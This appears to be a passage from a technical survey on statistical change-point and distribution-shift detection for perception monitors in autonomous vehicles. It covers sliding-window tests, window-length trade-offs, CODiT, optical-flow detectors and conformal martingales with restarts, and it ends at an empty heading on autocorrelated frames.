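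Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied KSWIN to the rewards of two software agents during training, with one value per episode. They flag a change when the gap exceeds $\sqrt{-\ln(\alpha)/m}$, where $m$ is the number of recent values and $\alpha$ is the significance level. They set $m = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.0002$, which gives a threshold of 0.92, so the ten recent values must lie almost entirely to one side of the reference. On raw rewards, the test missed the shift in two of three runs in each of two scenarios. On rewards smoothed over eight episodes, it detected the shifts after 104 and 52 episodes on average, but it had already raised about 300 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the shift. Smoothing probably caused many of these alarms, because the threshold assumes independent values and neighbouring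 smoothed values share most of their data. Some may also reflect real changes, since the agents were still learning. A further processing step cut the early alarms to about ten but lengthened the delays to 251 and 262 episodes.

A kernel two-sample test can work on more than a single score per frame. It usually takes feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a network computes from each image, and a kernel $k(x, y)$ that measures how similar two vectors are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

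$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X, X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y, Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X, Y),$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the window's distribution and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the reference. It compares the average similarity within each group with the average similarity between the groups. For suitable kernels it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it can reveal a shift that leaves the scores unchanged.

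The alarm threshold must account for the test running at every frame. *Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection* (2015) derives an approximate average run length (ARL) for such a kernel test. If the alarm sounds at $b$ standard deviations, the leading factor in the ARL is $e^{b^2/2}$, so the threshold grows only as $\sqrt{2\ln(\text{ARL})}$. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) shows that thresholds from such large-sample arguments can miss the intended ARL by a wide margin. Its method uses simulation to set a separate threshold for each time step, which keeps the chance of a false alarm the same at every step.

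### The effect of window length

Suppose a shift raises the average score by $\delta$ standard deviations. After $k$ shifted frames, the window contains $k$ shifted frames and $w - k$ normal ones, so its expected mean is $k\delta/w$. This reaches the threshold when

$$\frac{k\delta}{w} = \frac{z}{\sqrt{w}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k = \frac{z\sqrt{w}}{\delta}.$$

The window can hold at most $w$ shifted frames, so the expected mean reaches the threshold only if

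$$w \ge \left(\frac{z}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

If $z = 5$ and the scores follow a bell curve, about one normal window in 3.5 million crosses the threshold, or one every 48 hours at 20 frames a second. Separate false alarms are rarer, because overlapping windows tend to cross together. For a shift of one standard deviation, the expected mean of a 25-frame window reaches the threshold after 25 shifted frames, and that of a 100-frame window after 50. If the shift is half as large, the expected mean of the 25-frame window rises only to 0.5, below its threshold of 1.0. Noise still pushes about 0.6% of fully shifted windows over the threshold, so an alarm eventually occurs, typically after hundreds of frames.

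The table gives the number of shifted frames before the expected crossing, with a dash where the expected mean never reaches the threshold:

| Window length | Threshold on the mean | Shift of 2 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.67 | 8 | – | – | – |
| 25 | 1.00 | 13 | 25 | – | – |
| 100 | 0.50 | 25 | 50 | 100 | – |
| 400 | 0.25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |

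Quadrupling the window's length halves the smallest shift it can detect but doubles the delay for every shift the shorter window could detect, so no single length suits every shift. The 400-frame window takes five seconds to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The 25-frame window takes a quarter as long but misses much weaker shifts.

A window of exactly $(z/\delta)^2$ frames is also risky for the shift it was designed for. With 25 frames and a shift of one standard deviation, the expected mean of a full window is on the threshold, so each full window has only an even chance of crossing it. About one run in ten still has no alarm after 50 frames. A window of 49 frames crosses later, after 35 frames on average. But once it is full, its expected mean is two standard errors above the threshold, and at least 98% of runs have raised an alarm by then. The longer window is therefore better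 if the detection deadline is 50 frames after the onset.

Window length matters less for gradual shifts. If the average score rises steadily by 0.01 standard deviations per frame, windows of 25, 100 and 400 frames cross their alarm thresholds after about 112, 100 and 141 frames.

Results from experiments with more elaborate tests are broadly similar. In *High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics* (2026), a kernel test with a window of only ten samples detected strong changes quickly in simulated data. *Data-Adaptive Symmetric CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) calculates the best window length for a CUSUM variant that estimates the shift from recent data. Larger changes call for shorter windows. The best length has no closed formula, and the paper recommends setting a minimum where the calculation gives fewer than 20 samples.

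*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) uses the window only to estimate the size of the shift, which makes the choice of window length less critical. The estimate is used to update an ordinary CUSUM total, which can keep growing after the frames that contributed to it have left the window. As false alarms become rarer, this window can therefore grow more slowly than $\ln(\text{ARL})$, whereas the window of a window-limited GLR test must grow at least as fast as $\ln(\text{ARL})$.

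### Running several windows at once

A monitor can run all four windows from the table in parallel and raise an alarm when any of them crosses its threshold. The 9-frame window detects a shift of two standard deviations after about 8 frames, and the 400-frame window eventually detects a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. If the ideal window length for a shift lies between two of the available lengths, the longer window detects it, with at most about twice the delay of a window of the ideal length.

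Each extra window can cause more false alarms. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at one in 3.5 million per frame, an engineer can allow each of the four windows a quarter of that chance, which raises $z$ from 5 to 5.26. The shortest window that can detect a given shift, $(z/\delta)^2$, becomes 11% longer, so the window of 25 has to grow to 28. This is a small drawback compared with choosing the length badly. For normally distributed scores, running every possible length with the same $z$ is equivalent to a GLR test with a threshold of $z^2/2$ nats.

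*Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) notes that treating the width as unknown would seem to greatly increase the penalty for multiple tests. The four-way split overstates that penalty because windows that share frames often cross the threshold together. Using the same $z$ for every length also means that short windows cause most of the false alarms, since an hour of driving at 20 frames a second contains 8,000 non-overlapping windows of 9 frames but only 180 of 400. Setting a higher threshold for short windows and a lower one for long windows can correct this.

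### CODiT and the order of the frames

The window tests described so far don't depend on the order of the frames, so they can miss a shift that lies only in the motion, such as a skid in which each image could have come from ordinary driving. In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) built a detector for such shifts.

One method trains a network on windows of 16 consecutive frames from normal driving. Before the network receives a window, the training program does one of five things: it doubles the speed by skipping every second frame, shuffles the frames, reverses them, reverses only the second half, or leaves the window unchanged. The network learns to identify which of the five was done. It can do this well only if it has learned how normal frames follow one another, so its predictions tend to be worse on an unfamiliar sequence. The prediction error is the window's score.

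The program then calibrates on normal drives that the network did not train on. It picks one window at random from each drive, applies a random alteration and records the error. It repeats this $n$ times, usually 20, to get $n$ sets of normal errors.

When the vehicle is driving, the monitor takes the latest 16 frames, applies a random alteration and compares the error with one of the calibration sets. The result is a conformal p-value, roughly the share of normal errors that are at least as large:

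$$p = \frac{\#\{\text{calibration errors} \ge \text{new error}\} + 1}{\#\{\text{calibration errors}\} + 1}.$$

The monitor repeats this $n$ times with fresh alterations, because an abnormal window may happen to look normal under one of them. It then combines the p-values by Fisher's method. If $t$ is their product, the combined value is

$$F = t \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{(-\ln t)^i}{i!},$$

and the monitor flags the window if $F$ is below the chosen false-alarm rate $\epsilon$. Two p-values of 0.1, for example, combine to 0.056. The driving experiments had only 13 calibration drives, so no single p-value could be lower than 1 in 14, or 7%. Without the combination, the monitor could never have flagged a window at the 5% level.

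The main test used the driving simulator CARLA, with image-editing software that gradually added rain, fog, snow or darkness to 27 clear daytime drives. Kaur and colleagues counted the delay in windows, from the first one labelled as shifted:

| Detector | Fog | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODiT | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Optical flow | 5.4 | 0 | 85.4 |
| β-VAE | 19.7 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder | 33.1 | not available | 72.8 |

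(A β-VAE is a variational autoencoder trained to represent different image features, such as rain and brightness, in separate variables.) CODiT has very short delays, but the thresholds let every detector flag about 5% of normal windows. At 20 windows a second, that averages one false flag a second. A detector that flagged 5% of windows at random would need about 20 windows for its first flag, so several of the longer delays in the table are no better than chance. If a window counts as shifted only when all 16 of its frames are, even a delay of zero windows leaves out the 15 shifted frames that passed before the count began.

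Tests on motion support the idea more clearly. In one, the camera froze at a random point and kept delivering the same image. In another, the network trained on real videos of cars driving straight, and the test set included 100 videos of cars drifting sideways. CODiT separated normal from abnormal windows better than the optical-flow detector in both tests. On the drift videos, with $n = 5$, its AUROC rose from about 85% with the weakest set of three alterations to 91% with all five. (AUROC is the probability that a random abnormal window scores as more abnormal than a random normal one.) Windows of 18 and 20 frames also worked well on these videos.

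CODiT can also be used on data other than images. Kaur and colleagues trained it on stride measurements from healthy people and tested it on those of patients with three neurodegenerative diseases, using frequency filters in place of the video alterations. For amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, the AUROC was 69% with a window of 16 measurements, below a simpler baseline's 78%, but rose to 81% with a window of 20. The longer window made almost no difference for Parkinson's and Huntington's disease.

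The false-alarm guarantee is weaker than it looks because the proof assumes that the $n$ p-values are independent, as Fisher's method requires, but all of them come from the same 16 frames. A normal window that is slightly unusual may lower all of them at once. In the false-alarm experiments, the average rate matched $\epsilon$ fairly well when the calibration set was large, and was much lower than $\epsilon$ with only 14 calibration windows. Those experiments used values of $\epsilon$ from 5% to 50% and $n = 5$, where such a window affects the false-alarm rate less than it would with $n = 20$. They provide no evidence about a limit of one false alarm an hour.

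The guarantee also covers only one window at a time. Kaur, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended it to drives of any length in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees*. Their method merges the Fisher values of all the windows in a recording into one value, using a rule such as the arithmetic mean or the Bonferroni method, and bounds the false-alarm rate for the whole recording.

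These rules can be slow for a monitor that has to alarm during the drive. The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest value by the number of windows, so after an hour at 20 windows a second, a 5% limit requires a window with a Fisher value below about 0.0000007. The arithmetic mean is worse, because it still includes the earlier normal windows, whose values average about 0.5. Twice the arithmetic mean is a valid p-value even when the windows overlap, but after one minute of normal driving it would take 19 minutes of shifted windows with values near zero to bring it below 5%.

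### Optical-flow detectors

Optical flow measures motion more directly, by estimating how far and in which direction each part of the image has moved since the previous frame. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng, Ng and Easwaran, 2021) computes six flow fields from seven consecutive frames. One network compresses the horizontal motion and another the vertical, and the score measures how far the compressed values are from the distribution that the networks learned.

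At 25 frames a second, the six steps span 240 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.3 metres. To test the effect of the window, Feng and colleagues trained one version of the detector on all six flow fields and another on a single field, using real driving video, and tested both on simulated data. The abnormal events included crashes ahead and cars or pedestrians that suddenly appeared in the lane. With thresholds that caught 95% of abnormal cases, using six fields instead of one raised the share of flags that were correct from 37% to 79% for these events and from 41% to 100% for simulated rain.

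Flow also removes much of the scenery, so the detector works better in a new town. When Feng and colleagues trained on one data set and tested on the other, two single-image detectors fell to an AUROC of about 50% or less in six of eight tests, no better than guessing. The flow detector's performance changed little. For the same reason, it is poor at detecting loss of visibility. Fog barely changed the flow in their examples, and they proposed a separate image-based score for fog and darkness. The 85-window delay at night in the CODiT experiments is consistent with this weakness. *Robust Out-of-distribution Motion Detection and Localization in Autonomous CPS* (2021), a short work-in-progress paper, adds a conformal test to a flow detector to make its alarms more reliable.

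Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a search algorithm to choose between two and six flow fields for small robot cars. Six generally worked best, although fewer would have required less computation.

### Filling the window and computing the test

A longer window can delay an alarm because the vehicle has to wait for more shifted frames and the computer has more data to process. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, separate these two delays. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested shift detectors on photographs from others, in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Longer windows generally improved detection, but how much depended on the test. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative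 of the KS test that adds up the squared gaps instead of taking the largest, had a high detection rate even with 16 images, while another test needed far more.

Almansour and Tonguz timed only the computation, because the time to collect the images depends on the application. For a camera at 20 frames a second, windows of 16, 32 and 64 frames take 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 seconds to fill. A sliding window already full of normal frames may detect a strong shift sooner, since the shift crosses the threshold before every frame has been replaced. Almansour and Tonguz used windows that do not overlap, and every image in a shifted window came from the new collection. On a vehicle, a shift can begin partway through such a window. If that window contains too few shifted frames to raise an alarm, the monitor has to wait for the next one to fill, and with 64 frames the total delay can approach 6.4 seconds.

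Detectors that score one image at a time avoid the wait. In the same study, they took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image, but their AUROC was only 71 to 77% on the shift for which Almansour and Tonguz report both figures.

The computing time of a window test depends heavily on the software, the hardware and the amount of data. Almansour and Tonguz found that an MMD test on a graphics processor was faster than KS tests on an ordinary processor, and that the KS test ran at different speeds in two software libraries. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which tests for changes in e-commerce data, the MMD test took about 36 seconds per window position, roughly 480 times as long as a set of KS tests on the separate variables. A camera recording 20 frames per second would deliver about 720 frames in that time. The MMD test is slow because it compares every pair of samples. Cobb and colleagues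 reduced the computation per step so that it grows in proportion to the number of reference samples instead of its square.

For video detectors, computing time can limit window length. CODiT needs about 3 milliseconds for each altered copy of the window, so processing 20 copies one after another takes 60 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames. Feng and colleagues' six-field detector took 7.6 milliseconds on a workstation but about half a second on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer. To run it on the Pi, they cut the input to a single flow field, compressed the network and added an accelerator chip. Each detection then took 58 milliseconds, fast enough for about 17 frames a second, but the detector no longer had the longer window that had made most of its flags correct.

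## Conformal martingales and their delay

A conformal martingale needs only normal data, as a sliding window does, but it has no window to fill because it accumulates evidence frame by frame, like CUSUM. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) presents the method as a way to avoid CUSUM's strong assumptions about the data before and after a change. The method assumes only that the order of normal frames carries no information.

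### From scores to bets

The monitor begins by ranking each new score. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, rank it among all the frames so far, including a set of calibration frames collected beforehand. If $s_n$ is the score of frame $n$, its conformal p-value is

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : s_i > s_n\} + u_n\, \#\{i \le n : s_i = s_n\}}{n},$$

where $u_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. (The new frame always ties with itself.) A low p-value means that the frame looks stranger than nearly all the others. If there are 99 earlier frames and the new one scores higher than all of them, its p-value lies between 0 and 0.01.

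Frames are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent frames from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are any images in shuffled order. The newest frame's score is equally likely to have any rank among the scores of a set of exchangeable frames, so its p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. The p-values are also independent of one another. These properties hold for any score and any distribution of normal frames, but not for consecutive video frames, whose order matters.

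Uniform p-values allow a fair betting game. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the next p-value will be low. The bet is a nonnegative function $f$ that averages 1 on $[0, 1]$, and each frame's p-value $p$ multiplies the capital by $f(p)$. On normal frames the multiplier averages 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. If the capital grows large, the frames are probably no longer normal.

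The power bet is

$$f_\theta(p) = \theta\, p^{\theta - 1}, \qquad 0 < \theta < 1.$$

With $\theta = 0.5$ it becomes $0.5\,p^{-0.5}$. A frame with $p = 0.01$ multiplies the capital by 5, one with $p = 0.25$ leaves it unchanged, and one with $p = 1$ halves it.

### The test martingale and Ville's inequality

The capital after $n$ frames is the product of the multipliers:

$$S_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f(p_i), \qquad S_0 = 1.$$

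This is a test martingale, a process that starts at 1, never goes negative and, as long as nothing has changed, has an expected next value equal to its current one. Ville's inequality limits how often such a process can reach a high value:

$$\mathbb{P}(S_n \ge c \text{ for some } n) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $c$. The game is fair, so the average capital is still at most 1, which means the probability of reaching $c$ is at most $1/c$. A monitor that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long the drive.

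A value of $\theta$ near 0 suits strong shifts and one near 1 suits weak shifts. The gambler can avoid choosing by spreading the initial capital over all values:

$$M_n = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{n} \theta\, p_i^{\theta-1}\, d\theta.$$

An average of test martingales is a test martingale, so Ville's inequality still holds. Cai and Koutsoukos's detectors for emergency braking use such an average.

Betting on ranks loses little evidence. For Gaussian scores and a shift of one standard deviation, a test designed with both distributions known gains 0.5 nats of evidence per frame. With a large reference set, the bet $0.5\,p^{-0.5}$ gains about 0.42 nats and requires knowledge of neither distribution. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that converting scores into p-values preserves all of the KL divergence between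 shifted and normal scores. Information is lost earlier, when the monitor reduces a whole image to one score.

### The cost of a long normal drive

Suppose every shifted frame has $p = 0.01$ and the monitor bets with $0.5\,p^{-0.5}$. Starting from 1, the capital grows to 5, 25 and then 125, so it passes a threshold of 100 in three frames.

On normal frames, the multiplier averages 1 but its logarithm averages less than 0:

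$$\mathbb{E}[\ln f(p)] = \ln 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = -0.193.$$

(The 1 is the average of $-\ln p$ for a uniform p-value.) A few rare runs with huge gains keep the average capital at 1, while in a typical run the gambler goes steadily broke. After 1,000 normal frames, or 50 seconds at 20 frames a second, the logarithm is down to about −193. It has to climb back to 4.6, the logarithm of 100, and each shifted frame adds 1.61. The alarm therefore takes

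$$\frac{193 + 4.6}{1.61} \approx 123 \text{ frames,}$$

or about six seconds instead of a fraction of one. After an hour of normal driving it takes about 8,600 frames, more than seven minutes. A shift of one standard deviation is much worse, since it adds only 0.42 nats a frame. Its delay is 11 frames from a fresh start, 23 seconds after 1,000 normal frames and 27 minutes after an hour.

The mixture does better because some of its capital is in very cautious bets, with $\theta$ close to 1, which lose little on normal frames. With $p = 0.01$ on every shifted frame, its typical delay is about 36 frames after 1,000 normal frames and about 320 after an hour of normal frames, so the delay grows roughly with the square root of the normal period. This depends on having bets arbitrarily close to no bet. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which the delay of a mixture of only two bets still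 grows in proportion to the time before the shift.

### Restarts

The obvious remedy is to let the gambler start again. A conformal version of CUSUM, which Vovk and colleagues describe, compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value, and a conformal Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the growth since every earlier frame:

$$\text{CUSUM: } \max_{i<n} \frac{S_n}{S_i} \ge c, \qquad \text{Shiryaev–Roberts: } \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{S_n}{S_i} \ge c.$$

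Each term is the capital of a gambler who started with 1 just after frame $i$, so money lost before then doesn't matter.

Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM give a weaker guarantee, because they put a lower bound on the ARL but don't limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A new gambler joins at every frame with one unit of capital, so the Shiryaev–Roberts sum averages $n$ after $n$ normal frames. An alarm requires the sum to reach $c$, so on average at least $c$ units have gone in by then, and the ARL is at least $c$ frames. CUSUM takes the largest term instead of the sum, so it never alarms earlier than Shiryaev–Roberts and its ARL is at least as long. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that no procedure can have both a finite ARL and a cap below 100% on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, because any chance of never alarming on normal frames makes the ARL infinite.

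Under Ville's inequality, a threshold of 100 therefore guarantees at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in the monitor's lifetime, but with restarts it guarantees only an ARL of 100 frames, or five seconds. An ARL of 10 hours requires a threshold of 720,000, which conformal CUSUM reaches within nine frames if each has $p = 0.01$, regardless of how long the car has been driving. For a shift of one standard deviation, conformal CUSUM takes about 32 frames, compared with the 27 calculated earlier for a CUSUM that knows both distributions.

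The gambler can also restart without new money, by dividing the original unit among all possible start times. Liu and colleagues give the start at frame $s$ the share

$$\pi_s = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(s+1)} - \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(s+2)}.$$

These shares add up to 1, so the total is still a test martingale and Ville's inequality applies. Each share stays in cash until its start time, safe from losses on normal frames. It is small, however, and must grow by a factor of $100/\pi_s$ to trigger the alarm on its own. The extra evidence needed is $\ln(1/\pi_s)$ nats, or roughly $\ln s + 2\ln\ln s$. The table compares delays when every shifted frame has $p = 0.01$ and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%:

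| Betting strategy | Fresh start | After 1,000 normal frames | After an hour (72,000 frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\,p^{-0.5}$ throughout | 3 frames | about 123 | about 8,600 |
| Mixture over all $\theta$ | 3 frames | about 36 | about 320 |
| $0.5\,p^{-0.5}$, restarted with shares | 4 frames | at most 10 | at most 13 |

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas treat both kinds of restart as one method with different weights. Weights that add up to 1 cap the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and a weight of 1 at every frame guarantees the ARL. They also restart the mixture with its original division of capital, whereas in the formulas of Vovk and colleagues most of the capital has moved to cautious bets by the time of the shift. Their full method learns from recent ranks which p-values have become more common. For independent frames, its delay approaches $\ln T / D$ under a capped false-alarm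 probability and $\ln(\text{ARL})/D$ under an ARL guarantee, where $T$ is the number of normal frames before the shift and $D$ is the KL divergence. The second formula also gives the delay of CUSUM when both distributions are known. Both formulas are asymptotic and need a long normal period, from which the method learns what normal frames look like.

In one of their simulations, restarts cut the median delay by a factor of up to about 350 for a shift of 1.2 standard deviations. The comparison favors restarts because it used the bet $0.15\,p^{-0.85}$, which loses more than a nat per normal frame, about five times as much as $0.5\,p^{-0.5}$.

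Restarts can't make up for a bet that doesn't suit the shift, and the choice of score matters at least as much. Vovk and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 white wines and then switched to red ones. When the score was the distance to the nearest training sample, the median delay was 29 wines both without restarts and with CUSUM. When the score was the absolute error of one prediction model, the median was 720 without restarts and 721 with CUSUM. Restarts made almost no difference because the normal period was short and the betting strategy always left some capital unbet.

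### Fixed reference sets and predictive ranks

Another drawback of ranking each frame among all earlier ones is that shifted frames join the reference set and make later shifted frames look normal. Suppose 100 normal frames precede the shift and every shifted frame scores higher than all of them. The $k$-th shifted frame then has a p-value between 0 and $k/(100+k)$. The bet $0.5\,p^{-0.5}$ gains less and less on such frames, and after about 210 of them it reduces the capital on average. If the capital has not reached the threshold by then, it probably never will. With no calibration frames, a shift present from the first frame is undetectable, because the shifted frames are exchangeable. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), only a small fraction of 50 conformal martingales detected a shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than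 10%, even when the shift began somewhat after the first frame.

A monitor can avoid this by always ranking new frames against the same calibration set, but then the p-values are no longer independent. If the calibration frames happen to have unusually low scores, later normal frames tend to rank too high, and the martingale can grow large without any shift.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate this dependence exactly. The $n$ calibration scores divide the number line into $n+1$ gaps, and $R_t$ is the gap into which the score of frame $t$ falls. If nothing has changed, then

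$$\mathbb{P}(R_t = j \mid \text{earlier ranks}) = \frac{1 + N_j}{n + t},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of earlier monitored frames in gap $j$. With three calibration frames there are four gaps, each with a probability of 1/4 for the first monitored frame. If that frame lands in the top gap, the top gap's probability rises to 2/5 for the next frame and the others fall to 1/5, because a gap that has caught a frame is probably wide. The gambler bets against these updated probabilities instead of against uniform p-values. The game is then exactly fair, and Ville's inequality holds for any distribution of normal scores, averaged over possible calibration sets.

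Kuang and Xia's main version bets that new scores rank higher or lower than the calibration scores. After each frame it adjusts the size and direction of the bet with an algorithm called the online Newton step. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that a shifted score exceeds a normal one, minus one half. For a shift of one standard deviation this is 0.26. If the shift comes after $\nu$ normal frames, then with probability at least $1 - \alpha - \beta$ there is no false alarm before it, and the delay is at most

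$$C\left(r + \sqrt{\nu r}\right), \qquad r = \frac{1}{\Delta^2} \ln \frac{e(\nu+1)}{\alpha \beta |\Delta|}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, $\beta$ is the allowed chance of a later detection, and $C$ is a constant. The theorem assumes independent frames, a single fixed distribution after the shift, continuous normal scores, and a calibration set of size at least a constant times $r$. The proof sets $C$ to at least 2,048, so the theorem describes how the delay grows but not how long it is in practice.

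The square root comes from how the bet adapts. Each adjustment is divided by a total that grows with the number of frames, so after a long normal period the bet changes slowly. After $k$ shifted frames the bet is proportional to $k/\nu$, and the accumulated gain is proportional to $k^2/\nu$. The number of shifted frames needed to reach a given threshold therefore grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\nu}$.

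Kuang and Xia's simulations show this pattern. They used 1,000 calibration scores, a shift of two standard deviations and a 5% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The monitor detected 80% of shifts within 27 frames when the shift followed 200 normal frames, within 43 when it followed 600 and within 113 when it followed 4,000. The square-root rule predicts that the delay grows by a factor of 2.6 between 600 and 4,000 normal frames, which matches their results.

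Another test used corrupted photographs, with a classifier's uncertainty as the score and the corruption starting at the first monitored image. With only 20 calibration images, the monitor reached 80% detection after 28 images, compared with 176 for a standard conformal martingale with a growing reference set.

A bet on higher or lower ranks misses shifts that spread the scores evenly in both directions. Against three such shifts, it detected almost nothing in 1,000 frames. A second bet, on scores moving away from the middle, detected nearly all of them. Splitting the capital equally between the two bets covers both cases and raises the evidence needed by at most 0.7 nats.

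A small calibration set also limits what any monitor can detect. If the shift is present from the first monitored frame, an endless drive reveals the shifted distribution perfectly but adds nothing about the normal one. For bell-curve scores shifted by $\mu$ standard deviations, Kuang and Xia prove that no method with a distribution-free limit $\alpha$ on ever raising a false alarm can have a detection probability above

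$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\,|\mu| - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With 20 calibration frames, a shift of half a standard deviation and a 5% limit, that is 72%, however long the monitor runs.

### Delay that grows with the logarithm of time

Liu and colleagues combine a fixed calibration set with restarts. They build on the conditional conformal test martingale of Shalev Shaer and colleagues, which charges the gambler a tax to cover errors in the calibration set. If $v$ is the share of calibration scores at or below the new one, a bet of size $\eta$ between −1 and 1 multiplies the capital by

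$$1 + \kappa\left(\eta\,(v - \tfrac{1}{2}) - |\eta|\,\epsilon\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a limit on how far the share in the calibration set is likely to be from the true share, and $\kappa$ is a scaling factor that keeps the result from going negative. With 1,000 calibration scores and a 10% chance that the error exceeds the limit, $\epsilon$ is about 0.04. The tax applies to every nonzero bet, so a gambler who never changes the bet tends to lose money throughout the normal period. Liu and colleagues prove that with a constant bet, the expected detection delay grows at least linearly with the length of that period.

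Their method treats the bet as an investment, with capital in cash, in a bet on rising scores or in a bet on falling ones. At every frame it releases one of the shares $\pi_s$ into a new portfolio, spread over all possible divisions between the three. A portfolio that starts right after the shift has lost nothing beforehand, and it earns almost as much as the best constant bet on the shifted frames. For a shift after $t_0$ normal frames, the expected delay is at most

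$$\frac{20}{\Delta^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln(t_0+3) + 2\ln\ln(t_0+3)\right) + \frac{40}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{40}{\Delta^2} + \frac{192}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is now the distance of the average $v$ from one half after the shift, minus the average tax $\epsilon$. The theorem requires this to be positive, and again assumes independent frames and a fixed distribution after the shift.

As noted earlier, any monitor with a limit $\alpha$ on the chance of ever raising a false alarm has a delay that grows at least logarithmically. Liu and colleagues' exact bound is

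$$\max_{t \le t_0 \le 2t} \mathbb{E}\left[(\tau - t_0)^+\right] \ge \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{4D} \ln\frac{t}{\alpha} - O(\ln\ln t).$$

The proof divides the frames from $t$ to $2t$ into about $t/d$ blocks of $d$ frames each. The chances of a false alarm in these blocks add up to at most $\alpha$, so at least one block has a chance of at most about $\alpha d/t$. If the shift begins at the start of that block, the monitor needs roughly $\ln(t/\alpha d)$ nats of evidence to have a good chance of raising an alarm within the block, but $d$ shifted frames supply only $dD$ on average. So $d$, and with it the delay, must grow with the logarithm of $t$. This limit doesn't apply to a monitor with only an ARL guarantee, because its total false-alarm probability over all time need not stay below a fixed $\alpha$.

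In the experiments, the delays were far shorter than the upper bound. For a shift of one standard deviation after 4,000 normal frames, with 1,000 calibration scores and $\alpha$ at 5%, the bound is roughly 16,000 frames. The monitor detected 90% of these shifts within 72 frames, and Shaer and colleagues' method did so within 245. Kuang and Xia's monitor took 113 frames to detect 80% of shifts twice as large after the same normal period. The two papers' simulations were separate but used the same distribution of normal scores, calibration size and false-alarm limit, so this is good evidence that restarts matter more than an exact treatment of the ranks when the shift comes late.

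Liu and colleagues also tested their method on photographs from ImageNet-C, which have artificial noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion, again scoring each image by a classifier's uncertainty. After 8,000 clean images, with 1,000 for calibration, the median delay was 51 images, against 245 for Shaer and colleagues' method. The advantage was smallest for digital distortions, which were the hardest to detect. Restarts help less when the shift comes early. After only 125 clean images, the older methods were faster because they had a warm-up period and did not start betting until then.

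The false-alarm limit is set at 5%, but that guarantee holds only if the calibration set is not an unlucky one. Allowing a 10% chance of an unlucky set raises the overall limit to 14.5%. Kuang and Xia show that Shaer and colleagues' method, which has the same weakness, can also fail when many scores are tied. It raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs when every score was either 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming continuous scores, but a monitor that rounds its scores heavily could still have the problem.

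None of these experiments used driving video, and even the longest normal period, 8,000 images, would last less than seven minutes at 20 frames a second. Longer drives also make the computation harder. The memory needed by Liu and colleagues' fast algorithm grows with the square of the number of frames. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's algorithm, as written, updates every bet from every start time, or about 2.6 billion updates per new frame after an hour at 20 frames a second. Conformal CUSUM with a single power bet needs one multiplication per frame, but it offers only the ARL guarantee.

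## Why consecutive sensor frames carry less evidence than they seem to

Most of the delays calculated so far assume independent frames, but consecutive camera frames are far from independent. An odd billboard stays in view for a second or more and raises the score of every frame it appears in, so a camera running at 20 frames a second produces at least 20 high scores from one object. If each frame has a p-value of 0.01, the bet $0.5\,p^{-0.5}$ multiplies the capital by 5 per frame, or by about 95 trillion over 20 frames, even though the car may have passed the billboard without trouble.

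Statisticians call this autocorrelation. The simplest model of it is first-order autoregressive noise, in which each score's deviation from the average is a fraction $\rho$ of the previous deviation plus some fresh noise:

$$Z_t = \rho Z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

The examples below use $\rho = 0.9$. At 20 frames a second, this gives a correlation of about 0.35 between scores half a second apart and 0.12 between scores one second apart. Real scores may be more or less correlated.

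### False alarms from tests that assume independence

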